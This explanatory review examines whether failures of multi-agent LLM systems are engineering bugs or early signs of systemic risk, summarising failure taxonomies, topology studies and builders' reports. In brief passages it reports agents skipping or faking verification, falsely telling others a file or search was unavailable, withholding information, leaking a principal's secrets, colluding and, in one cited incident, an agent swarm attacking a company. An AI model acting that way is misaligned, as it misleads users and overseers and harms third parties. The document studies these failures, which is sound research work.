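# Are the Failures of Multi-Agent LLM Systems Engineering Bugs or Early Signs of Systemic Risk?

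## What is in dispute, and what would tell the readings apart?

A multi-agent LLM system is two or more AI agents that run on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) and exchange messages or share an environment. Developers use such systems to write software, research questions and process documents. The systems often fail, and people who study them disagree about why. Many engineers see ordinary defects that mostly disappear as a technology matures, while some safety researchers see early cases of a problem that testing one agent at a time will not reveal.

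### Agents, orchestrators and topologies

An agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes the loop as three repeated steps in which the model plans, acts through its tools and observes the result. The agent also has instructions and a memory of what has happened so far. Its context is the text the model receives when it picks its next step, and during a run the agent's only information about other agents is what reaches that context.

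Suppose someone wants a small program that renames holiday photos by the time they were taken. One agent could do the whole job, or a team might have a planner that splits up the work, a coder that writes the program and a reviewer that tries it on sample photos. If the planner also hands out the parts and combines the results, it is an orchestrator, and the other two are its subagents. The trace is the full record of the run, including every message, piece of reasoning and action.

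Suppose the finished program deletes one of any two photos taken in the same second. The user gets the same broken program whether the coder ignored an instruction about duplicates, nobody gave the reviewer the job of checking for them, or the planner left duplicates to the reviewer while the reviewer assumed the plan was complete.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can message each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares the main types. In an independent topology, the agents never exchange messages, and a final step combines their outputs. In the paper's version, that step only concatenates them, so nothing catches a mistake. In a centralized topology, all messages pass through an orchestrator, which can check the work but is also a bottleneck. In a decentralized topology, every agent can message every other, and they debate for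 several rounds until they agree. A hybrid topology has a central orchestrator but also lets subagents send some messages directly to each other.

### Three readings of a failed run

On one reading, the failures come from unreliable individual agents. Language models invent facts, lose track of long tasks and ignore instructions, and a team of them has more chances to do so. Even Reid and colleagues, who study multi-agent failure, say that cascades of error begin with one agent's mistake. They cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure. If that pattern is general, the way to prevent these failures is to build better models.

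Another reading is that the failures come from bad design, just as a firm full of capable people can still fail if nobody knows who signs off on what. Cemri and colleagues took this view in their 2025 study of failed runs; *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" of failures. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a company chatbot passes on a contractor's travel request as a sentence of plain text. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, takes the contractor for an executive at head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with compulsory fields for airport and cabin class would have prevented the mistake without a change of model.

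Both of these are "engineering bug" readings. They disagree about what to repair, but on either of them ordinary repair will do.

The interaction reading goes further, holding that connecting agents can produce failures that no agent shows alone, even when each agent is reliable and has a clear role. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) puts this most strongly, with the hypothesis that "even perfect local alignment cannot prevent emergent failure" once feedback, topology and collective incentives dominate behaviour. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) uses cases, including the attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face, to argue that safety often fails to "compose". A group may lack the good properties of its members and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. If so, a developer could test every agent thoroughly and still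 release an unsafe system.

Yale sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow distinguished component failure accidents from system accidents. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, the difference is whether the designers had anticipated how the failures would interact. Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. Interactive complexity means that events can unfold in sequences that are unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible to the operators. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in systems with both properties, not because they are frequent.

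In Perrow's accidents, parts do fail, though each failure is trivial and has a backup. The engineer Nancy Leveson also allowed for accidents in which no part fails. *System safety* (2018) quotes her category of "component interaction accidents", which is separate from component failure, and her proposal to treat safety as a problem of control instead of reliability. Engineers in this tradition don't share Perrow's fatalism. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* concedes that nobody can usually predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that hazard analysis, simpler designs and looser coupling can prevent whole classes of them. So even if the interaction reading is right, engineering could still be the answer, though it would have to cover the whole system and not only the agents in it.

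### Four terms and three types

An interaction failure is one that needs at least two agents and is absent when a single agent does the whole task. An emergent failure is an interaction failure that occurs although each agent, judged alone, behaves acceptably. Such a failure can have a simple cause. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on an Indian rule (pull over to the left), then put both on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The failure is emergent because each driver kept to its own rule, and anyone who can impose one rule on both drivers can fix it.

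A correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or surroundings, even if they exchange no messages. Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide across many agents and damage a whole system, such as a market or a network.

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. In conflict, the agents have different goals and fail to cooperate where cooperation would have left them better off. In a benchmark the paper cites, where agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. In collusion, the agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the German petrol market,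 where the spread of pricing algorithms (not language models) raised margins by 28% in some local markets.

The planner, coder and reviewer work for one user on one task, so when they fail together, the failure will nearly always be miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing an objective that conflicts with the outcome people want. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents "failing incompetently" from agents that "fail competently". Most of the failures it selects involve incompetence.

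### Two calculations

Take a task with five steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. Assume that the steps fail independently and that one bad step spoils the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

If each of five independent steps has a 5% chance of failing, nearly a quarter of runs fail, whether five agents take one step each or one agent takes all five. Frequent failure in a long chain is therefore not evidence that interaction between agents is the cause. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite news articles repeatedly, and the share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They present this as a risk of AI networks, and it may be one, but a loss of about 6% per rewrite is enough to produce the decline, and one agent rewriting its own work eight times might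 do as badly.

A gap between the success rates of a team and a lone agent would be evidence of interaction effects. If one agent succeeded 77% of the time and a team of five succeeded 60% of the time, the team's four handovers would have to account for the difference. A loss at 6% of handovers would be enough. A team can also do better than a lone agent, since a good reviewer catches mistakes that the lone agent would have left in.

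The other calculation concerns checking. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same errors, 10% get through, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Even if only half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% of errors get through, fifty times the independent rate.

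Real models do share errors. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure is not a miss rate, so it cannot be used directly in the calculation above. But it does mean that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks, and a voting scheme will count their shared error as confirmation.

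### Four tests

Four questions help separate the readings. Does the failure disappear when one agent does the task on the same budget? Does it shrink with better models? Does a local repair, such as a new instruction or a check at one handover, remove it? Does it occur when every agent follows its instructions?

| Test | If agents are unreliable | If the design is bad | If interaction is the cause |
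|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, same budget | Failure remains | Vanishes if the fault lay in roles or handovers | Vanishes |
| Better models | Shrinks | Changes little | Miscoordination may shrink; conflict and collusion may grow |
| Local repair | Helps only by catching errors | Removes it | Failure returns in another form |
| All agents did as told | No | Often yes | Yes, in the emergent cases |

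The one-agent test should control for computing because teams tend to use more of it than single agents. Kim and colleagues held the prompts and tools constant and matched the total number of steps, so the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone. A collection of failed team runs cannot replace this comparison. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, deliberately examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to learn how discussions go wrong, but it doesn't show how often one agent would have failed on the same questions.

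No single answer settles which reading is right. A failure that disappears when one agent does the whole task is by definition an interaction failure, but it can still be an engineering bug. The botched flight booking would pass this test, and its cause was a missing form. A failure that shrinks as models improve fits the unreliable-agents reading, but Hammond and colleagues predict the same for miscoordination. Even when every agent follows its instructions, the fault can lie with whoever gave them, as it did when the two drivers were given incompatible rules.

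Local repair is the easiest test to misread, because almost any accident looks repairable once investigators have found the cause. The test therefore depends on who knew about the fault beforehand. *Machine Failing* (2024) illustrates this with the Patriot air-defence battery that failed to stop a Scud missile at Dhahran in 1991, when 28 soldiers died. The system was complex and tightly coupled, as Perrow's theory of "normal" accidents requires. But specialists already knew about the timing error and had written a patch, which was not a priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer so long without a restart. *Machine Failing* therefore argues that the accident was not "normal". If developers repair one handover between agents after another and new failures keep appearing in places nobody predicted, that would support the interaction reading, even though each repair worked.

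The interaction reading is strongest when a failure disappears with a single agent, persists with better models, returns after local repairs, and occurs among agents that all followed sensible instructions.

### From a small team to systemic risk

A failure that met all four conditions would be a systemic risk only if it also spread to agents outside the team or occurred in many teams at once, and did so faster than people could contain it. A miscommunication among the planner, coder and reviewer affects only the one user who receives the bad program.

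How far a failure can spread depends on how many links exist between agents. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. Coding tools that start several workers under an orchestrator were the main exception, and customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. These arrangements are loosely coupled in Perrow's sense, and a misunderstanding inside one mostly stays there.

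Failures can coincide even when agents have no links to each other. Reid and colleagues use "destabilising dynamics" for many agents responding independently to the same signal at the same moment, and compare the result to a flash crash, a sudden collapse of market prices. The one-agent test can be misleading in such cases. If a thousand companies each replaced their team of agents with a single agent running on the same model, the interaction failures inside those teams would disappear. But if the model consistently missed one kind of security flaw, all thousand companies could still ship that flaw in the same week.

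## What did "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" find?

Much of the debate over whether these failures are engineering bugs or early signs of systemic risk draws on one dataset. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks for building agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 modes. They call this list the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

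Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the frameworks, and they depend heavily on the task. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company, solved 25% of one set of small programming projects and almost 90% of HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems. The models are also old. The newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. Most runs used that model or GPT-4o, and others used GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and the open models Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama.

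### How the researchers built the taxonomy

Six experts read 150 traces from five of the frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. The experts used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers label what they see without fixing categories in advance and stop when new cases produce no new labels.

To check that the labels meant the same thing to different people, three experts independently labelled 15 traces, five at a time. After each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

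κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time, however well they understand the failure modes.

The team then had OpenAI's o1 model label the full set, using the definitions and worked examples. On a test set, o1 agreed with the experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, since (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

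When experts applied the finished definitions to two frameworks that hadn't been used to develop them, their kappa was 0.79, which is still good agreement. This means that people can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't show that a label identifies the cause of a failure.

### The fourteen failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
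| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its role, for instance by acting as another agent | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | Agents redo steps they have already finished | 15.7% |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
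| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent fails to pass on something that others need | 0.85% |
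| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent tells it | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Agents stop before they have met the goal | 6.2% |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
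| Task verification | Incorrect verification | Agents check the work and still pass an error | 9.1% |

The paper's example of information withholding comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervisor agent had the user's login details, and each of the other agents could operate one app. The phone agent had the required username format but didn't send it to the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't request it. The logins kept failing, so the task failed. A single agent with the login details and the app's documentation in its context would have had nothing to withhold, so this looks like a real interaction failure. Like the botched flight booking, it is also easy to fix, for example with a login request that states the format.

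Incomplete verification can happen without a team, since a single agent could easily test its own code too superficially. When ChatDev wrote a chess program, its reviewing agents checked superficial things such as whether the code compiled but never checked it against the rules of chess, and the program was unusable. In a similar run on MetaGPT, another framework modelled on a software company, the tests checked whether a knight could make a legal move but did not cover the restrictions on how pieces move.

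### What the shares count

The percentages must be shares of all recorded failures, because they add up to 100% and one run can contain several failures. Cemri and colleagues describe them as the prevalence of each mode across the 1,642 traces, which makes it sound as if 15.7% of runs involved step repetition. Rates per run can be far higher. When ChatDev ran on CodeLlama, 97 of 100 runs repeated steps.

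System design accounts for about 44% of recorded failures, inter-agent misalignment for 32% and verification for 24%. The mix depends on which frameworks the researchers ran most. ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied 760 of the traces, while three of the other frameworks supplied only 30 each. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives different figures of 42%, 37% and 21%, which are based on a little over 200 traces and apparently come from an earlier version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

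Most of the 32% of failures classed as misalignment are of kinds that a single agent can commit alone. The largest of these is reasoning-action mismatch, and another is task derailment. In one trace, an agent correctly worked out that a man had spent $4,500 on livestock, then answered a question nobody had asked, about how much money he had left. A lone agent can also restart a conversation or fail to ask its user for clarification. Only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input require a second agent by definition, and together they make up 2.75% of recorded failures.

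Cemri and colleagues do not sort their modes this way, and the sorting is weak because it relies on definitions rather than on what happened in each run. Their own example of reasoning-action mismatch involves a handover, in which a "navigator" agent worked out how to fix a bug but left the fix out of its message to the planner. Similarly, if a planner drops a requirement before the coder sees it, an annotator may well record a broken task specification. The true share of interaction failures could therefore be well above 3%, though the 32% is not an estimate of it either.

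### The repairs

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive agent too early. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the testing agent to look for edge cases. The success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. It reached 40.6% with a new topology, in which work loops back until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the team has dealt with every review.

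These scores correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks solved out of 32. The paper gives no margin of error, and a gain of three tasks could easily be luck. The looping version probably also used more computing than the original, so part of its gain may come from extra attempts. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already did well, the two repairs raised the score from 89.6% to only 90.3% and 91.5%.

The other framework was AG2, which the researchers tested on 200 maths problems with six repetitions. The gains depended on the model:

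| AG2 version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair of agents | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three agents (solver, coder, verifier) | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the small gain from the three-agent version was not statistically significant. The better prompt asked the agents to check the answer step by step and to answer "None" when a problem lacked necessary data. The old prompt had no such instruction about missing data, and in one of the paper's traces an agent keeps telling its partner to continue with a problem that cannot be solved. Both instructions would probably help a single agent too.

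These results weakly favour bad design over interaction as the explanation on the local-repair test. The repairs helped, and by the LLM annotator's count they reduced failures across the modes, with no sign that the failures had moved elsewhere. But the best version of ChatDev still failed 19 of 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues conclude that reliable teams need deeper redesign. Someone who favours the interaction explanation could equally say that the repairs didn't reach the cause.

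### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough. Their data allow a rough test of this, because they ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and on the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion). The table shows how many of 100 runs contained each of eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
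|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 76 | 35 | 94 | 12 |
| Step repetition | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Task derailment | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 93 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Premature termination | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| No or incomplete verification | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |
| Incorrect verification | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |

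Across all 14 modes, the stronger model cut the average number of failures per run from 6.9 to 2.5. In ChatDev, the agents still repeated steps and failed to stop when they should have. In MetaGPT, both problems decreased, but incomplete checking hardly changed and premature termination became more common. Both frameworks used the same model, so the difference in which failures remained must come from the frameworks.

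The comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MetaGPT supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures, but verification failures were common with both models. GPT-4o was also the older model, so using a newer model does not guarantee a better team.

This is good evidence that design matters, but weaker evidence for the conjecture, which is about models that did not yet exist. A trend from CodeLlama to Qwen can't show which failures would survive several further generations of models. The researchers also see a role for better models. They argue that better message formats often won't cure misalignment, because agents fail to work out what other agents need to know, and they suggest training models to do this better.

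Design also shapes which failures appear. With GPT-4o in both frameworks, MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures, perhaps because ChatDev has separate phases for testing and review. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 851 of the MAST traces and found a strong association between topology and type of failure. Each framework in those traces has only one topology, so the association could reflect other features of the frameworks. However, they report similar patterns in 408 runs of their own, in which they varied the topology within a single codebase.

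Cemri and colleagues argue that bad design causes the failures, though they allow that models matter too. They cite Perrow and research on how well-designed organisations prevent catastrophic failures, but make no claim about systemic risk. The agent teams they studied worked on self-contained tasks such as games, maths problems and software bugs, and they did not examine whether a failure could spread beyond the team.

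### How far to trust the labels

The study's biggest gap is that it has no single-agent baseline. All the traces come from teams, even though the researchers built their AppWorld team from an existing single agent that could have served as the comparison. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* calls single-agent failure modes "an essential baseline" for analysing teams. Comparing how often each completes the task would be fairer than comparing counts of MAST labels. As *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out, several of the inter-agent modes can only occur if agents communicate, so a single agent would score zero on them however badly it did.

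Failure modes also occur in successful runs. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT without telling the LLM annotator which runs had succeeded. Their rates for the individual failure modes add up to about 1.0 to 1.1 recorded failures per successful run and 1.3 to 1.4 per failed run, which is not a large difference. In MetaGPT, violations of the task specification were twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones.

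The researchers conclude that some failure modes are more "fatal" than others, and cite information withholding as one that appears almost only in failed runs. This example seems to rest on very few cases, because the percentages fit a sample of 30 runs per framework, which would mean that information withholding appeared in one failed run per framework.

Most of the labels come from a model. Humans labelled failure modes in 210 of the 1,642 traces, and the set with labels from three experts contains only 21. Liu and colleagues gave MAST's original annotation prompt to a newer model, GPT-5.4. Its labels scored 0.363 against the released ones on macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and false labels, and gives each of the 14 modes equal weight. Several modes had fewer than 20 positive cases among the 851 traces, which makes a high score difficult. The new labels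 may be better or worse than the old ones, but the shares in the table of failure modes could change considerably with a different annotator.

### What the 2026 taxonomies add

MAST covers only part of what goes wrong for people who build with agents. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures of both single agents and teams from public GitHub discussions and code changes. Their taxonomy has 65 types, and 63% of the GitHub failures fall into types with no counterpart in MAST. Many of these are ordinary engineering problems with tools, infrastructure or interfaces to other software. GitHub users may be more likely to report such problems than subtle reasoning errors, so the 63% figure doesn't show how common these failures are in practice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

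MAST has no failure mode for agents agreeing too soon, even among its communication failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* fills this gap with a taxonomy built from 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. Failures to recover from an error appear in 94.9% of these debates, but that figure is not very informative by itself, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

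The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones, and agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 8% and 60%, respectively. The researchers labelled the two groups by different methods, so they interpret only large gaps like these.

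They also tracked agents that started with the right answer while the majority was wrong. These agents failed to change the result in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in about 6%. This kind of failure needs at least two agents, and MAST's failure mode for ignoring another agent's input covers only part of it. Some agents ignored a good correction, while others gave up a correct answer because their peers disagreed.

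MAST also assumes that all the agents work for the same person or organisation. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each had private files and served a different person or organisation. They did more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. MAST has no category for some of the 20 failure modes they found, such as an agent telling a negotiating partner something its own side wants kept secret.

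Other failures look familiar. Lead agents often didn't contact any other agent unless the task said which documents the others held. One lead agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although an agent it could have messaged had the file. The researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In one run, the only agent with web access tried its built-in browsing tool, found it blocked and told the others that it could not look anything up. In another run, an agent in the same position used a different tool and found the answer.

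So newer models can still fail to ask and fail to check. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, but not about how often, and their tasks differ from those in MAST, so we can't tell from the two studies whether these failures are becoming rarer. They found that claims were checked when the rules of the exchange required it, for instance through an automatic comparison of results.

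## How many of these failures come from single agents and poor design?

The MAST data can't show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided. Companies that sell agents face the same question whenever they choose a design, and two of them published their answers at almost the same time in June 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wrote "Don't Build Multi-Agents", and Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote "How we built our multi-agent research system".

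### Two builders, two answers

Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan illustrates the case against teams of agents with Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator splits the work of cloning the game between two subagents. One makes a background that looks like a Super Mario level, and the other draws a bird that belongs in a different game. Each subagent has only the information the orchestrator gave it. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone.

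To fix this, Yan recommends giving every subagent the full trace so far, but thinks this is not enough when subagents work in parallel. Every action involves small, unstated decisions, such as an art style or a choice of software library, and one subagent can't see what another is deciding at that moment. Yan says builders "almost always have to actually make sure this decision is shared with everyone else". The safer design is to do the work in a single sequence, in which each step starts with a full record of the steps before it. That record eventually outgrows the model's context, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it.

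Cosine, a rival company, calls the Flappy Bird example a straw man in *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, arguing that real systems have an orchestrator that keeps track of the whole job. But Yan's example also has an orchestrator, and the trouble comes from decisions that the subagents make without consulting it.

Yan's argument describes an interaction failure, since one agent building the whole game would have had its own scenery in context when it drew the bird. The failure may even be emergent, because each subagent did a reasonable job of what it was asked. The argument is often taken as support for the "engineering bug" side, and in one sense it is, because the fix is known and simple. But using one agent avoids the problem without explaining it, and isn't possible when the agents belong to different companies. O'Reilly's *Why multi-agent systems need memory engineering* makes a related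 diagnosis, that agents exchange messages well enough but have no shared record of what is true and what they have already decided.

Anthropic's research system uses a lead agent that plans a search and several subagents that carry it out in parallel. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal test. Better models can't explain the higher score, because the subagents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4.

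Extra computing could explain why the team beat the single agent. According to Anthropic figures reported by Constellation Research, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many. If those averages apply to the test, the team used nearly four times the tokens of the agent it beat. The result shows that the system is useful for someone willing to pay for it, but not that a team beats one agent on the same budget.

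The two posts conflict less than their titles suggest. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that Anthropic's subagents mostly read, while those in Cognition's example write. Two agents searching different websites may return contradictory reports, but they can't break each other's work the way two agents writing the same program can.

### What Cognition changed its mind about

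Ten months later Yan published a partial reversal. Cognition wrote that a "narrower class" of systems now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents may advise but only one changes the code.

The most successful example is Cognition's review agent. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the post, says that the agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that Devin writes, and that 58% of them are severe. Surprisingly, the reviewer starts without the coder's context and reads only the changes and whatever other code it needs. Cognition's main explanation is "context rot", the tendency of models to reason less well as their context fills up. After hours of work, the coder's context contains a lot of irrelevant material that the reviewer's doesn't.

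This qualifies the advice to share everything. Losing context in a handover can ruin a job, but an agent with a fresh context can catch mistakes that the original agent would keep making. The figures come from the company that sells the reviewer, though, and don't include how many of its reports were false alarms.

In a second design, Cognition let a small, fast model call a larger one for help. This worked less well because the small model often failed to identify when it needed help or what to request. ZenML reports that Cognition thinks solving this will take training, since prompting had not been enough. Cognition also runs manager agents that split large projects among child agents, but it calls free-form swarms "mostly a distraction".

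### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the builders' reports lack. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, using a single agent and four team topologies, for 260 configurations in total. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
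|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

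Across all results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied so much by task that this average is not very informative. The two coding benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, too few for small differences to be meaningful.

A trace from PlanCraft shows how a team can add unnecessary work to a simple task. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. Across the benchmarks, centralized teams averaged about 28 turns per task and single agents about 7 on the same total token budget, so the teams had fewer tokens for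 reasoning in each turn.

Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations, and none has to wait for the others.

The losses on PlanCraft count as interaction failures under the one-agent test, but the remedy is not to split a three-step job among agents. The worst result, the 70% drop, came from independent agents, which send each other no messages, so miscommunication can't explain it. A more likely cause is that each agent got a fraction of the budget and nothing checked its work.

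Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent success rate),

with the variables in standardised units. The expression reaches zero at 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The rule held for about 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Still, the exact threshold is shaky. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Kim and colleagues treat the 0.236 as a directional pattern once they allow for having only six benchmarks.

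### Does a team multiply errors by 17?

A widely quoted figure from the same study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this cannot mean that they fail 17.2 times as many tasks. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times their failure rate.

The study has two measures of amplification. The task-level measure is the one most readers have in mind:

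amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In their paper's pooled results, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.18. For the other three topologies the ratio is between 0.98 and 1.03, so on average they failed about as often as a single agent.

The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures create. The corresponding figure for centralized teams is 4.4. These figures may matter for token costs, but they did not predict success in the regression after the researchers controlled for the other measures.

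The study's breakdown of errors separates the explanations better. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated communication rules. Forgetting established information was far more common, at a baseline rate of 16% to 25%, and centralized teams cut it to 8.3%. So a simple team with an orchestrator that checked the work removed more of these ordinary errors than it added through poor coordination.

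### What share of a team's failures would a single agent share?

Tran and Kiela (2026) defend the single-agent view most directly. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, they call a single agent "the strongest default architecture for multi-hop reasoning". A multi-hop question, such as where a film's director was born, requires linking several facts. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs and gave each the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers.

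Their theoretical argument uses a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that one agent writes from C for the next. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that has C could always write M itself and then decide as the team would have, so the best possible single agent is never worse than the team.

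The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context and that the messages contain only information from C. Anthropic's research subagents break the second assumption because they find new information. Tran and Kiela tested only text questions without tools, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's.

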